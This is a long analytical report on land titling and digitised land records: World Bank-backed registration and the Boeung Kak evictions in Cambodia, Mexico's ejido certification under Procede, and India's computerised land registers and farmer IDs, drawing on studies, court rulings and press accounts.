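The effects on these households are less well documented than the number of titles. *Property rights, productivity and common property resources* uses a household survey from 2003 and 2004 and finds that plots with ownership papers were more productive and more valuable than others, though the papers did little to improve access to credit. The differences between plots may partly reflect which ones had papers in the first place. In a student study, Sry compared farmers in villages inside and outside the programme in 2004 and 2008 and found no gain in farm productivity. Farmers may still value titles that don't raise productivity, and the Panel reports evidence that most recipients saw theirs as a step forward.

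The state controlled about 80% of Cambodia, and nobody had mapped the boundary between public and private land. The 2001 land law let people become owners of land they had long possessed, but not if it was "state public land" such as lakes and parks. So when officials decided whether to register a plot, they were often deciding whether it belonged to the occupant or to the state.

The project's founding document ruled out titling in areas "where disputes are likely" until the parties had agreed on the status of the land. The Panel took this to mean that officials should settle disputes before issuing titles. Over time, the government, donors and project staff came to treat the rule as permission to leave out disputed land. They had a target of a million titles, and the project introduced performance-based pay. Some of the Panel's interviewees called the approach "going for the low-hanging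 fruits". Work on mapping state land and resolving disputes, which was supposed to protect poorer residents, fell far behind.

An independent review reported in early 2006 that registration was harming about a fifth of households in 13 of the 19 districts its team visited, usually because officials refused to register land the household possessed or used. The families received no documented reasons for the refusals and no information about how to contest the state's claim.

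### Boeung Kak

Boeung Kak was a lake in central Phnom Penh, and about 4,250 families lived on and around it. Many had settled there after the fall of the Khmer Rouge. They held papers that village or commune chiefs had signed, along with utility bills and official family books. They used these documents to buy, sell and inherit houses, and local authorities recognised the transactions.

In August 2005 the government agreed in principle to let a private company, Shukaku, develop the site. In March 2006 the city declared the whole surrounding commune an adjudication area, and residents expected officials to examine their claims. The map that officials displayed from January 4 to February 2, 2007 showed only village boundaries around the lake and listed the owners as "unknown". On February 6 the city gave Shukaku a 99-year lease on 133 hectares, including the lake, for $79 million.

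The project's management office later told the Bank that residents could not receive titles because the city claimed the area as state public land. In August 2008, the government reclassified it as state *private* land, a category open to private ownership. The Panel concluded that residents could then reasonably expect a hearing for their own claims, but they did not get one. Later that month the company began pumping sand into the lake, which flooded houses.

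The city offered families three choices: $8,500 in cash, a home more than 20 kilometres away plus $500, or a new home on the site after four years at the distant one. Few trusted the last offer. When residents asked a court to halt the evictions, the court sent them to the Cadastral Commission, which handles land disputes and had already received their complaint. One resident told the Panel of moving to the lake as a child in 1982, to a house that the family built and had papers for. The family was the last in its community to leave. The parents used the compensation to buy land on the edge of the city, and their son now rents a small room for $35 a month.

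The Panel found that officials had denied the residents due process, and that flaws in the project's design had allowed officials to exclude land arbitrarily. It also faulted the Bank's managers, who heard about the exclusion on a visit in June 2008 and raised no concerns. The Bank had prepared a resettlement plan for people whom the state evicted after taking title to their land, but nobody applied it. The state had not formally taken title at Boeung Kak, but the Bank's management later accepted that the lease had settled the question of title in practice, and that the plan should have applied.

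Cambodia's land ministry rejected the finding of unjust exclusion, as The Phnom Penh Post's *State responds World Bank* reports. The government and the other donors argued that the area was in dispute and so had never been part of the titling. Registration did not start the evictions in Phnom Penh. The city had forced out about 11,000 families between 1998 and 2003, and the plans for the lake were older than the adjudication notice. The developer might well have got the land without any titling project, but the project hurt the residents by making their local papers much weaker evidence. Those papers had some standing before because few people in the city had anything better. They lost much of it once the state had promised to examine every claim in the commune and then recorded the owners as unknown.

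The Bank had limited leverage. In September 2009 its managers proposed suspending the project while the two sides discussed resettlement, but the government cancelled the remaining money instead. In August 2011 the Bank stopped approving new projects in Cambodia. A year later it reported that the government had given 631 of the remaining families titles to 12.44 hectares. The U.S. Treasury's *Report of the United States Alternate Executive Director of the World Bank* (2014) found 66 families still without titles or compensation, and no clear plan to support the 3,500 or so the city had already moved. The Bank resumed lending in 2016 with $130 million for four projects, according to the Associated Press's *World Bank ends suspension of development aid to Cambodia*. The United States declined to support the decision, and in *Cambodia CEN and Economic Development Project* (2016) the Treasury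 questioned whether the Bank had fully learned the lessons of earlier projects.

### The argument over World Bank land programmes

In May 2024 the World Bank announced a global land programme to give 100 million people more secure tenure within five years. The Oakland Institute, an American think tank, published the fullest attack on it, *Climatewash* (Mousseau and Currier, 2025). Mousseau and Currier argue that once a government has issued titles, it treats untitled land as public and can allocate it to investors. They also argue that owners can sell or mortgage titled land, and may lose it to banks.

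The evidence for the argument about untitled land is strong in Cambodia, where the 2006 review found the same pattern well beyond Boeung Kak. But titling does not always have this effect. Farmers in Benin gained from a programme in which villagers did the mapping and no developer was seeking the land. The Panel's expert similarly thought that titling had worked where there was little competition for land, but could be counterproductive where rising prices attracted powerful buyers.

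The evidence on whether titled families lose land to lenders varies with who is lending. In Buenos Aires, hardly any titled families could get a mortgage, so there was little risk of losing a house to a bank. In Cambodia, microfinance lenders expanded very quickly, and the average loan rose from $409 in 2006 to $4,578 in 2023, or from 67% to 188% of annual output per person. These figures come from the *Compliance Investigation Report Regarding IFC's Exposure to Financial Institutions in Cambodia* (2025) by CAO, the watchdog for the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's private investment arm. IFC had put money into the lenders. CAO investigated complaints from 18 borrowers and found that lenders relied heavily on land as collateral. Borrowers described pressure to sell land to repay their loans.

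The project's titles were not necessarily to blame, because all seven Indigenous borrowers in the case reported that lenders had accepted "soft" titles, which local officials certify without an entry in the national register. The plots lay on land their communities held under collective titles. Cambodian law forbids lenders to take a collective title as collateral, but lenders avoided the ban by accepting individual papers for parts of the same land. Borrowers also reported that village and commune chiefs had promoted the loans and summoned people who fell behind on repayments. In these cases, local officials helped lenders bypass a protection recorded in the central register.

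The watchdog's findings caused disagreement within IFC. According to ICIJ (2026), IFC's managers tried to stop the investigation in 2023, arguing that it fell outside the watchdog's mandate, but later withdrew the objection. In June 2026, IFC (2026) announced that its board had approved help for the 18 borrowers, including loan restructuring, but recognised "no policy noncompliance". Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia* (2026) reports that the head of the watchdog resigned the next day. IFC had called the alleged harms serious but objected that its environmental and social rules did not cover a lender's own customers.

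The World Bank's *Land* answers some of the criticism. It lists the rights of Indigenous peoples, local communities and women among the Bank's priorities, and reports that 42% of the 8 million parcels registered with its money in Indonesia went to women. The Bank's resettlement rules, in force since 2018, require a social and legal assessment before a titling project begins. They also protect people who must leave because the project has determined that their land belongs to the state. This protection is a real improvement on the 2002 rules, but it might still miss a case like Boeung Kak, where officials wrote "unknown" and avoided determining who owned the land. Mousseau and Currier also point out that a community may gain recognition of its land without the right to refuse a mine on it.

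Cambodia has meanwhile sped up registration. In July 2026 Prime Minister Hun Manet told residents of Kandal province that teams had measured 14 million parcels and issued nearly 10 million titles, and that they should finish by the end of 2027 (*Selected Comments of Samdech Moha Borvor Thipadei Hun Manet*). He said de Soto's *The Mystery of Capital* was the first economics book, apart from textbooks, that he had read from cover to cover. He also said that some owners could not collect their new titles because a bank or microfinance lender was holding the old papers, and that others could not afford the taxes and fees. His totals do not include the number of claims that officials have refused, which was the warning sign in 2006.

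## Mexico: village assemblies certify their own land

Cambodian officials decided which claims to examine and could leave a whole neighbourhood off the register. Mexico gave its farming villages more say. Under the Procede programme, which ran from 1993 to 2006, government surveyors drew the maps and a national registry issued certificates, but a village assembly had to approve the list of who held which plot. Procede covered almost half of the country's land, so it is a large test of whether local people can stay in charge of what a central register records.

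### Land to use but not to sell

After the revolution of 1910, Mexican governments expropriated large estates and gave the land to groups of peasants. Each group formed an *ejido*, a farming community in which each member (*ejidatario*) had a plot to farm, a share in the common pasture and forest, and a site for a house. By 1992 about 3.5 million families had received 103 million hectares.

*Delinking Land Rights from Land Use* (de Janvry, Emerick and colleagues, 2015) describes the strict conditions that came with the land. Members could not sell or rent out their plots or hire workers. Anyone who left a plot uncultivated for two years in a row was supposed to lose it to the next person on a waiting list. A commission in each state enforced this rule and could also remove individual members. Many people broke the rules, and some regions had a black market in plots.

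The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) governed Mexico from 1929 to 2000, and the president of an ejido's governing committee was often a local boss allied with it. According to *Land titling and political alternation* (Sanchez and Sarantides, 2025), these bosses handed out parcels, farm supplies and welfare, settled disputes and mobilised votes. State companies controlled credit, crop insurance and the sale of harvests, so a farmer who fell out with the party could lose access to these as well as a plot.

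*Authoritarian Survival and Poverty Traps* (Albertus, Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues, 2016) argues that the PRI accepted an inefficient system because it kept rural voters dependent. The study used data on Mexican states from 1917 to 1992 and found that governments distributed more land in election years and where there was a threat of rural unrest. Support for the PRI also eroded more slowly in states that received more land, although those states grew more slowly in the long term as a result. *Political constraints and state capacity* (Fergusson, Larreguy and Riaño, 2015) found that the party placed ejidos farther from municipal seats where it expected more opposition.

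These patterns are good evidence that the party used land to stay in power, but weaker evidence of why it withheld full ownership, since a government can also hand out full titles before an election. Procede offered a more direct test because it changed the rights of people who already had land.

The PRI itself began the change. It had cut state support for ejidos in the late 1980s, which weakened the exchange of favours for votes. Mexico was also negotiating a free trade agreement with the United States and Canada, and the party's technocrats thought farmers with such limited rights could not compete. In 1992 they used the PRI's majority in Congress to amend the constitution.

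### How an ejido certified its land

*Are land reforms granting complete property rights politically risky?* (de Janvry, Gonzalez-Navarro and Sadoulet, 2014) describes the procedure, which had five main steps.

1. Federal officials explained the programme, and the assembly decided by simple majority whether to let the surveyors in.
2. Members and surveyors from the national statistics agency measured the plots and worked out who held each one.
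3. The surveyors produced a map with the names of those who held each parcel, house plot and share of common land. It went on public display for a month, and a federal agrarian office and new agrarian courts dealt with disputes.
4. A second assembly voted on the finished map, which needed a supermajority.
5. The National Agrarian Registry recorded the result and issued certificates to everyone on the list at once, often at a ceremony where the president of Mexico handed them out.

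The median ejido took 13 months to complete the process and registered 14 legal disputes. Certificate holders could then rent out their land, hire workers, leave fields fallow or sell to another member. They could sell to outsiders or mortgage the land only if they had full private ownership, which the assembly had to approve in another vote.

By 2006 Procede had certified about 88 million hectares in 28,681 ejidos and similar communities. About 62 million of these remained common land, where members held shares rather than separate fields. This part of the register came fairly close to the nested arrangement that Ostrom's work suggests, with an official outer boundary and local rules inside it.

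The villages had less freedom than the two votes suggest. De Janvry and his co-authors call Procede "very much a top-down Federal program" and say members had limited discretion. Many ejidos distrusted it at first, but programme managers said resistance faded once members saw that a certificate made it easier to prove ownership when they applied for federal support. This also meant that refusing put a village at a disadvantage. Some communities in Chiapas and Oaxaca refused anyway, because a fixed list would have undermined their own rules about membership and access to land.

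### Comparing early and late ejidos

Surveyors could not visit every ejido at once. They had finished nearly half by 1997 and most of the rest by 2006, which let economists compare ejidos that already had certificates with those still waiting. If, for example, the share of households with a migrant rose by three percentage points in a newly certified ejido and by two points in an uncertified one over the same years, economists would attribute the extra point to the certificates.

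De Janvry and colleagues did this for thousands of households with the equation

*y* = *δC* + *γ* + *α* + *βx* + *ε*.

Here *y* indicates whether a household has a migrant, and *C* is 1 if its ejido has certificates and 0 if not. The term *γ* accounts for permanent differences between ejidos, such as distance from a city, and *α* accounts for changes that affected all ejidos in a given year. The term *βx* adjusts for household characteristics, *ε* is random error, and *δ* is the estimated effect of certification.

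The ejidos that Procede reached first were smaller, wealthier and closer to cities. These lasting differences do not bias the result, but a difference in population trends would. The researchers therefore looked at the 1980s, before the programme existed, and found that population had changed at almost the same rate in places that would get certificates early as in places that would get them late.

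### Votes

To study voting, de Janvry, Gonzalez-Navarro and Sadoulet matched ejidos to about 19,000 small electoral districts and followed them through six congressional elections from 1994 to 2009. They estimate that certifying land for a district's whole population raised the vote share of the National Action Party (PAN), the conservative and pro-market opposition, by 1.5 percentage points from an average of 21.4%. The effect grew to 4.4 points after 15 years. Voters did not reward whichever party had issued their certificates.

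The three economists think that farmers with a marketable asset came to prefer a pro-market party. The shift was larger near cities, where land is worth more, and smaller in areas growing corn and beans, which the state had traditionally subsidised. But *Vote Suppression and Insecure Property Rights*, which covers 10,000 municipal elections, gives more support to the idea that certificates freed voters from pressure. Certificates also raised the opposition vote in those elections, but the effect disappeared in municipalities where the PRI had already lost an election. A party that has lost office can't credibly threaten to take somebody's plot, so a certificate adds little protection. If ownership had instead changed people's views about markets, the effect should have continued in those municipalities.

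This fits the argument of Albertus and colleagues, though the effect was modest and the PRI had other problems. The finding may also depend on the data and method used. In *Mexico's land certification program*, a conference version of the research, Gonzalez-Navarro, de Janvry and Sadoulet found no evidence that certificates had reduced the vote for the party in power.

### Leaving the village

Certificates also let people leave without losing their land. In a sample of poor villages between 1997 and 2000, de Janvry and colleagues found that certified households were 28% more likely to have a migrant member, an increase of 1.5 percentage points on an average of 5.3%. Census data from 17,328 localities show that certification reduced population by about 4% during the 1990s, or nearly 70,000 people. The same localities lost about 350,000 people for other reasons.

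The old cultivation rule seems to have kept people from migrating. Removing it had the largest effect where the soil was poor and among households with little land, for whom farming paid worst. This resembles Peru, where titles freed adults from guarding their homes. De Janvry and colleagues found little support for the alternative explanation that families sold or rented out land to pay for the journey. Some of the villages had already received randomly allocated government cash grants, so their residents should have needed money from land less, but certificates increased migration there just as much.

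Satellite images and some 45 million farm subsidy payments show that the cultivated area stayed about the same even though there were fewer farmers, while the average farm grew by 5 to 10% in ejidos certified early, compared with those certified late. Households in ejidos that had held certificates for at least six months spent 16.7% more on goods other than food, but their food consumption did not change.

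De Janvry and colleagues take the rise in spending as evidence that powerful members did not use the programme to drive out weaker ones. That conclusion is too strong, because the surveys covered only about two and a half years, and average spending can rise while some people who farmed without a formal right lose their fields.

### Who counted as the village

Only ejidatarios voted in the assembly, and many people who lived in an ejido were not ejidatarios. Under the old law a member could pass the right to only one heir, so younger children and their families often lived in the village without it. *Land, law, and indigeneity in Mexico* (Torres-Mazuera, 2025) reports that even in 2022 women made up only 27% of ejidatarios. Over the decades the members had become a privileged group that made decisions for the whole settlement.

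Before certification, many assemblies had been more generous than the law. In parts of Yucatán, for example, villagers without membership could clear a field for maize on the common land. *Inseguridad certificada de tierras indígenas en México* (Torres Mazuera, 2025) describes similar arrangements in the Chenes region of Campeche and in Valle Nacional, Oaxaca, where relatives of members farmed common land with the assembly's agreement but lost that access after Procede. Assemblies also left some people off the list of parcel holders because they lived elsewhere, had faulty papers or were out of favor in local politics.

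Other assemblies used the same procedure to include people. In the Sierra de Santa Marta in Veracruz, many sons and other relatives of ejidatarios gained legal recognition as new members or as possessors, who hold land without being members. Some ejidos in Yucatán registered collective parcels, although the programme's designers had favoured individual ones. Because control was local, the registers were quite different, depending on who ran the assembly and what they wanted.

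A more flexible form might have preserved some of the informal permissions. The Social Tenure Domain Model, a land-recording tool from the UN's housing agency, UN-Habitat, and its partners, links people or groups to a piece of land through relationships such as ownership, tenancy, seasonal grazing or plain occupation, and several can apply to the same land. A registry using it could have listed a nephew's maize field on the common land in Campeche. Pilots such as one in the informal settlements of Mbale, Uganda, have mainly tested whether residents can collect this information themselves, rather than whether an entry later protects someone with a weak claim. An assembly that wanted the nephew gone could still have left him out, and even if it had listed him, a court might not have enforced the entry.

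Some villages lost land because of the national survey. In Hopelchén, Campeche, precise measurements showed that Maya villagers had been using areas that legally belonged to the nation. Much of this land passed into private ownership, was later sold, and now belongs to colonies of Mennonite farmers. The assemblies controlled the list of names inside the boundary but could not vote on where the boundary lay.

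### Ejido land since certification

Supporters of the reform hoped to privatise ejido land within two years, and critics expected a popular revolt. *Land Concentration in Mexico after PROCEDE* reports that neither had happened after ten years. Conversion to full private ownership has since grown, removing about 3.5 million hectares from the ejidos between 2010 and 2022, equal to 14% of the area that Procede certified as individual parcels. Yet *Legal Fictions and the Commodification of Ejido Land in Mexico* (Torres-Mazuera, 2025) counts only 2,058 ejidos, or 7.2% of the total, that entered formal conversion between 1993 and 2023.

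Some assemblies have slowed the land market. Torres-Mazuera (2015) found that ejidatarios had made their own rules that put the collective interest first and limited speculation. In some other ejidos, assemblies have sold membership to business owners, lawyers and former officials, who now make up a good part of the members. The 1992 reform made this easier by letting ejidatarios keep their rights without living in the village, working the land or attending meetings.

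Certificates gave less protection where the land became valuable. Torres Mazuera reports that powerful business owners on the Caribbean coast worked with state officials to dispossess Maya ejidatarios by force. Elsewhere, companies and officials have deceived, threatened or co-opted ejido members to obtain votes and leases.

The decline of the local bosses also had mixed effects on violence. In *Land Titles and Violent Conflict in Rural Mexico*, Castaneda Dower and Pfutze (2020) found that certificates reduced violent deaths on average between 1993 and 2007, but only in municipalities where the PRI had never lost an election. Sanchez and Sarantides found that where certification coincided with the election of an opposition mayor, the chance of an organised-crime killing rose by about two percentage points, nearly doubling the average of 2.3%. They suggest that drug cartels could acquire or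 extort individual plots more easily once the party's bosses no longer controlled the land or protected established traffickers. This explanation is plausible, but the data do not show cartels taking over certified plots.

Investors can often gain control of ejido land without formal conversion. They use informal deals, legal loopholes and bureaucratic exceptions, which Torres-Mazuera regards as the main way villagers lose land. The National Agrarian Registry can therefore keep listing a plot as ejido land long after an outside investor has taken control of it.

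## India's computerised land records

Indian states mostly computerised their land records without villages' approval, whereas Mexico's surveyors could not register a village's plots until its assembly had voted twice. Under a central government scheme that began in 1991, the states copied paper registers into databases, usually without measuring the fields or asking the people who farmed them. By September 2017 they had computerised 86% of land records but had finished new surveys in only 9% of villages, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Land Records and Titles in India*. The databases used no machine learning, and clerks or contractors' employees typed in the entries.

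### Four records of one field

A single field in India can appear in at least four records. A registered deed shows that somebody sold it, the revenue department's record of rights names the holder, tax receipts show who pays, and a survey map shows where it lies. Different departments keep these records and often don't tell each other about changes. The record of rights grew out of lists that landlords kept before independence to collect rent, so it was designed to show possession, not ownership. PRS Legislative Research says that a registrar checks the identities of buyer and seller but may never check the plot. Heirs who divide a farm don't have to register the division, and many families avoid registration because it is expensive.

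After a sale, the buyer must also get the name in the record of rights changed, a separate step called mutation. In 2019 Bihar tried to make registered deeds match the record of rights by letting registrars refuse a sale unless the seller could show a mutation in his or her own name. Owners objected that they could not get this proof, and so could not sell, because the state had not finished its land surveys. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in *Samiullah* in 2025, as SCC Online's *Supreme Court quashes Bihar Rule mandating mutation proof for property registration* (2025) reports. The judges also asked India's Law Commission to study whether newer technology could join the records, and mentioned blockchain. A blockchain is a shared ledger whose entries are very hard to alter, even if they were wrong when first made.

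Singh (2026), who used to run Bihar's land department, suggests in *The missing grammar of land governance* comparing the record for any plot with the map and with who is in possession. If all three agree, the claim is fairly safe. If they differ, the record may be out of date, or the occupant may be there illegally or under custom, and only an inquiry can establish which. Computerising the record does not establish what the map shows or who is in possession.

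### Bhoomi in Karnataka

The southern state of Karnataka was an early and much-praised example. Its Bhoomi ("land") project computerised 20 million records covering nearly 30,000 villages and 6.7 million landowners. The state then legally abolished the handwritten versions, according to The Communication Initiative.

Under the paper system, a farmer who had bought or inherited land applied to the village accountant. The accountant was supposed to notify everyone with an interest and post a notice at the village office, and after 30 days a revenue inspector could update the record. A case study from the Computer Society of India found that accountants often neither notified people nor posted the notice, and that an update could take one to two years. Farmers also waited days and paid bribes to get a copy of their own record, which banks required for loans. A farmer named Puttappa told Dawn,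 "You couldn't even fight in the courts, because you didn't have the records."

Bhoomi let farmers print a copy of a land record at a kiosk straight away, for 15 rupees according to India Together. Copies had officially been free, but villagers said they used to pay the village accountant 5 rupees for each one, as well as bribes to have changes of ownership recorded. Applications to change a record now joined a first-come, first-served queue, which made it harder for an official to delay one in the hope of a bribe. The tahsildar, the officer in charge of a sub-district, had to log in with a thumbprint and approve every change.

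Chawla, in *Using ICTs enable better land administration*, credits the system's links to registration offices and banks with having "removed human discretion", but it is more accurate to say that Bhoomi moved some of the discretion from the village to the tahsildar's office. This helped farmers with a greedy village accountant, but was less helpful to those whose claims depended on an understanding known to the accountant and not to the tahsildar.

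Critics of the project asked who gained from this move. Raman and Benjamin (2013), in *Property and politics in globalising Bangalore*, argue that digitised titles became a tool in struggles over land and over power within the state. *The Rhetoric and Reality of Transparency* argues that publishing land records can weaken poorer groups, because it turns a political claim to land into a technical question about data. Both build on fieldwork around Bangalore by Solomon Benjamin and colleagues, who reported in 2007 that bribes and delays in land transactions had risen after computerisation, and that very large buyers had used the new system to acquire land during the city's property boom.

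These findings conflict less than they seem to. Bhoomi's supporters mostly measured how quickly and cheaply a farmer could get a copy of a land record, while its critics looked at who ended up with land on the edge of booming Bangalore. The critics' evidence does not show that computerisation hurt ordinary farmers far from the city. Faster, cheaper copies also do not help a family whose claim was never in the register.

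### Telangana without its village officers

Telangana's paper land records were unreliable before the state computerised them. *Report No 6 of 2016 on Revenue Sector* (2016), by India's national auditor, CAG, found that the sub-district's register listed 183 acres of government land in the village of Gundlapally, while the village account, which should have matched, listed 130. By one estimate in Land Portal's *Lords of all they survey*, 80% of the state's landowners lacked at least one of the three requirements for full legal status: possession, a passbook and an entry in the revenue records.

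Village revenue officers kept many of these records and had a reputation for taking bribes. The state abolished the post in September 2020. The Dharani portal opened the following month under a new land law, which also closed the revenue courts where officials had heard disputes. The government had reason to complain about the officers, because their registers were in poor condition, but they were also the officials most likely to know who in a family had sold which field.

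Dharani used data that the revenue department had loaded in 2016 without visiting the fields, and much of it came from 1930s surveys. In early 2025 officials compared the portal with the Sethwar, the basic land register that the state completed in 1956. Deccan Chronicle's *8-lakh acre gap found in land record, Dharani* reports that the portal had contained about 800,000 acres too many, of which officials had by then removed some 200,000. In the districts still to be corrected, Dharani listed 3.28 million acres, over a fifth more than the 2.70 million in the Sethwar.

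Officials had created most of the surplus by subdividing survey numbers, which identify each parcel, into pieces that added up to more than the whole. The owners of this non-existent land collected farm payments, crop loan waivers and insurance. Mana Voice's *Telangana govt issues pattas for 1300 acres of non-existent land* reports that a survey of 4,380 acres in one sub-district found passbooks for 1,300 acres more than existed. Much of what Dharani got wrong therefore began with local officials, some of them dishonest, rather than with the software, but the portal made their entries the basis for statewide payments.

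Farmers had few ways to correct the record. Many had bought land years earlier with a *sada bainama*, an unregistered sale agreement on plain paper. In October and November 2020 the government invited them to apply for recognition, and more than 900,000 applied, covering nearly a million acres. The state's High Court then halted the process because the new land law had no provision for such sales, South First reports.

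Other owners could not sell because Telangana had put their land on a list of land that nobody may register, such as forests and temple property. Where the government owned part of a survey number, officials often listed the entire number, including the privately owned part. The revenue minister blamed officials who had sent the list to registrars without checking it, and about 6,000 cases were pending in the High Court, according to South First. Deccan Chronicle's *Government Holds 13.82 Lakh Acres Across The State As Per Revenue Records* reports that more than 12,000 people complained at public hearings that their land was wrongly on the list. According to Deccan Chronicle, a revised list added about 1.8 million acres of farmland without passbooks, and officials planned to enforce it by locking the survey numbers on the land and registration portals. A passbook can be missing because of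 a mistake in the register, so a single error could leave an owner without a passbook and unable to sell.

A new state government, elected in December 2023, replaced the law and the portal. The Bhu Bharati Act took effect in April 2025 and brought back appeals to revenue officials. The state also began appointing village-level officers again, under a new title. But corrections remained slow. In 2026 Telangana Today reported server outages and rejected applications, and said the portal offered its correction facility only in pilot villages.

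In November 2026 the Telangana government announced a six-phase land survey, the first full one in nearly a century, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana Plans Six-Phase Resurvey in Agricultural Lands* (2026). A pilot in one village in Sangareddy district had already exposed large differences between the fields and the records. A major cause, according to Reddy (2026) in *Agri Land Re-Survey Exposes Huge Discrepancies In Land Records*, was that officials had created new subdivisions for buyers without deleting the land from the sellers' accounts. If a farmer with ten acres sold four, the register would still show ten for the seller as well as four for the buyer, a total of fourteen. Reddy reports that neither Dharani nor Bhu Bharati had an effective way to resolve all such cases.

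Surveyors expect to locate boundaries to within three centimetres, but they cannot always tell where the boundaries used to be. Telangana Today reports that 63 villages in three districts have lost their revenue maps because of poor maintenance. *In Salaarnagar, a slow undoing of Dharani errors under Bhu Bharati* describes surveyors at work in the hamlet where the brothers lost 20 guntas to a cousin. They used a map from the 1950s while villagers disputed the size of their plots. Even if the measurements are perfect, someone must still decide whose passbook should lose the surplus acres.

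### How an old error gains force

Basingh Munda farms in Daragama, a village in the eastern state of Jharkhand. He is an Adivasi, a member of one of India's indigenous peoples. Records from 2017 show him and his brothers holding 52 acres and 52 dismil (a dismil is a hundredth of an acre). In 2023 an online tax receipt listed 52 acres and 5 dismil. Someone apparently left off the last digit, reducing the family's recorded holding by nearly half an acre. Pulitzer Center's *In the Land of Birsa Munda's Rebellion, a New Dispossession* (2026) reports that he took his documents to the revenue office, 20 kilometres away, in 2023 and again in 2024, but the entry was still wrong in January 2025.

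A mistake like this did less damage when the register was a book and an official came to the village. Kalyan Nag, an activist who has worked on land records there for a decade, recalls that officials used to visit periodically, discuss competing claims and update the entries. They also drew family trees showing who descended from the recorded owner. These trees were important because most of Daragama's records still name somebody who is dead, but villagers can no longer get them. An official who knew the family could ignore a wrong figure or an old name, or correct it on the next visit.

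Computerisation removed these safeguards one at a time. The operators copied names and areas, but a survey by the campaign group Save the Khatiyan found that most online records omitted the village notes, which listed pending disputes among other things. In 2023 thieves took land maps from a high-security office in Ranchi, the state capital. Rashmi Katyayan, a lawyer who advises the state's land department, said this left nothing to verify the online maps against. Karnataka had removed a similar check by law when it abolished its handwritten records.

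Meanwhile more offices began to rely on the entry. Jharkhand's portal carries a disclaimer that its records are for information only, but Save the Khatiyan warned that courts would treat a printed tax receipt as final evidence in a dispute. A mistake that was once in only one of several books thus becomes the only version that outsiders see, which Singh describes as giving "inherited errors new authority". The family then has to disprove it, and Elina Horo, an activist in Ranchi, says that people sometimes spend 60,000 to 70,000 rupees on a correction.

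Digitisation can also allow fraud. Lali Devi, who leased a plot in Jharkhand's Latehar district, says a land broker got it registered in somebody else's name during digitisation and threatened her for months to make her leave. She was beaten in August 2023 and lost the land and her irrigation equipment.

Sukesh Ranjan, a revenue inspector in Khunti district, defends the change by comparing it to online banking, though he accepts that records are missing and could not say when officials would finish the corrections. The comparison is fair on convenience, but bank customers can usually check their own balance, while most people in Daragama do not know how to log in to the land portal and were not told when their records moved.

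The Jharkhand High Court took up the problem in June 2026, after a farmer complained that the online register listed somebody else as the holder of his ancestor's land. In *W.P.(C) No. 3953 of 2026* (2026), Justice Ananda Sen wrote that the court had seen such cases "time and again" and blamed data-entry operators at outside agencies. The judge found no evidence that any revenue officer had ever verified their work. Circle officers, who run the local revenue offices, must now compare every online entry, old or new, with the physical register and sign it digitally. The portal may show only signed entries.

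This gives a named official responsibility for each entry, which Telangana's portal lacked. It also relies on the paper record being correct. The farmer said that in his case the older survey record had the correct name and the current one had somebody else's, so the circle officer might have to choose between two official papers. The signature creates a presumption that the online entry is a true copy. If an officer with thousands of entries signs them without checking, a wrong one will be harder to challenge than before.

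### Fertiliser and farmer IDs in Madhya Pradesh

In June 2026 about 250 Adivasi farmers from Dagadkhedi, a village in the central state of Madhya Pradesh, held a sit-in at their sub-district office. They said that since the state digitised its land records after 2004, it had listed many of their fields as government land, although their families had farmed the fields for generations and had decades-old receipts. They had been complaining for nearly 15 years. According to the Free Press Journal, they gave the tahsildar, a local revenue official, a copy of 2022 state rules that let a village assembly recommend corrections to land records but leave the decision to officials. Officials replied that they were examining the old records.

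Some changes elsewhere in the state look deliberate. In Sagar district, Virsing Gond said he had held his land for 60 years, but the digital record listed 40 acres of it under nine people from another village council. Down To Earth's *Dalits and Adivasis in Madhya Pradesh allege digital land records fudged* reports that the research group Land Conflict Watch found documents proving that somebody had tampered with records for more than 100 acres in the area.

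Because of the missing entries, the Dagadkhedi farmers could not get bank loans or payments from PM-Kisan, the central government's income support for farmers. Free Press Journal reports that they could not get fertiliser tokens either. Since April 2026 Madhya Pradesh has distributed subsidised fertiliser through a portal called e-Vikas, which uses fixed rules to set each farmer's share from recorded landholding and crops. The state wanted the portal to end panic buying, diversion and long queues. In The Economic Times' *e-Vikas is driving behavioural shift towards need-based fertiliser use among farmers*, the state's agriculture secretary, Nishant Warwade, said the portal had served about 1.3 million farmers and virtually eliminated the queues. A farmer from Vidisha told the same newspaper, in *From queues to QR codes*, that buying fertiliser had become considerably easier.

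Other farmers fared worse. For *Digitisation rush*, Shagun spent an October morning at a village service centre where the operator needed almost an hour to get the first token. Ram Bharose Damle, aged 70, had come for five days in a row to buy fertiliser for one acre. When a bag finally became available to him on the portal, the collection point was 35 to 40 kilometres away. These farmers were on the register, and their trouble came from a failing website and limited stock, which better land records would not fix.

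E-Vikas draws on AgriStack, a national system that links three registers, covering farmers, mapped plots and the crops on those plots. IMPRI's *Digital Agriculture Mission 2024* reports that governments had issued more than 103 million farmer IDs by August 2026, close to the target of 110 million. The ID is meant to let farmers claim crop insurance, loans and disaster relief, and sell crops to the government, without proving the same facts at each office. Maharashtra used the system to pay farmers more than 140 billion rupees for crop losses within five days, according to official figures published by VogueStock.

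But the farmer register takes its land data from the record of rights, so an owner missing from that record may also have trouble with the ID. Even an accurate record of ownership leaves out tenants. Tenant holdings rose from 9.9% to 17.3% of the total in the 16 years to 2018–19, and reached 42% in Andhra Pradesh, according to IndiaSpend's *A Digital AgriStack Could Help Farmers Access Services*. The economist R. Ramakumar told IndiaSpend that it was unclear how a system based on land records would recognise tenants. More than half of India's agricultural workers are labourers, who have no plot to link to an ID.

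The government says the register includes tenants and sharecroppers. The Pioneer's *How Agri stack can catalyse reforms in land revenue administration* explains that an owner could digitally authorise the person who farms the land to claim the benefits. Because the farmer register is separate from the record of ownership, owners should have less reason to worry that a tenant will use it to claim the land. The design is sensible, but it lets the owner decide whether the tenant is registered. Most states ban or restrict the leasing of farmland, so an owner who authorises a tenant may be recording an illegal lease. An owner may also prefer to keep the payments.

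Citizen Matters' *Updating land records in Telangana* reports that the state's update of its land records before Dharani left out an estimated 1.4 million tenant farmers, who also missed the farm payments that went to landowners. Under the old arrangements, a village officer could at least see who was working the land. AgriStack's crop survey still sends people to the fields, but recording a crop does not by itself entitle the person who planted it to anything.

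### Property cards from drone surveys

In one large programme, SVAMITVA, India's government surveys the land itself instead of starting from the old register. It uses drones and fixed satellite-positioning stations to map the inhabited part of each village, and then issues property cards to the owners. The ministry in charge says that officials verify the maps on the ground and settle disputes before they finalise a card. Most of the computerisation programmes left out this step. Singh also proposes using AI to compare parcel layouts and flag omissions, but warns that AI cannot fix defective maps or incomplete records.

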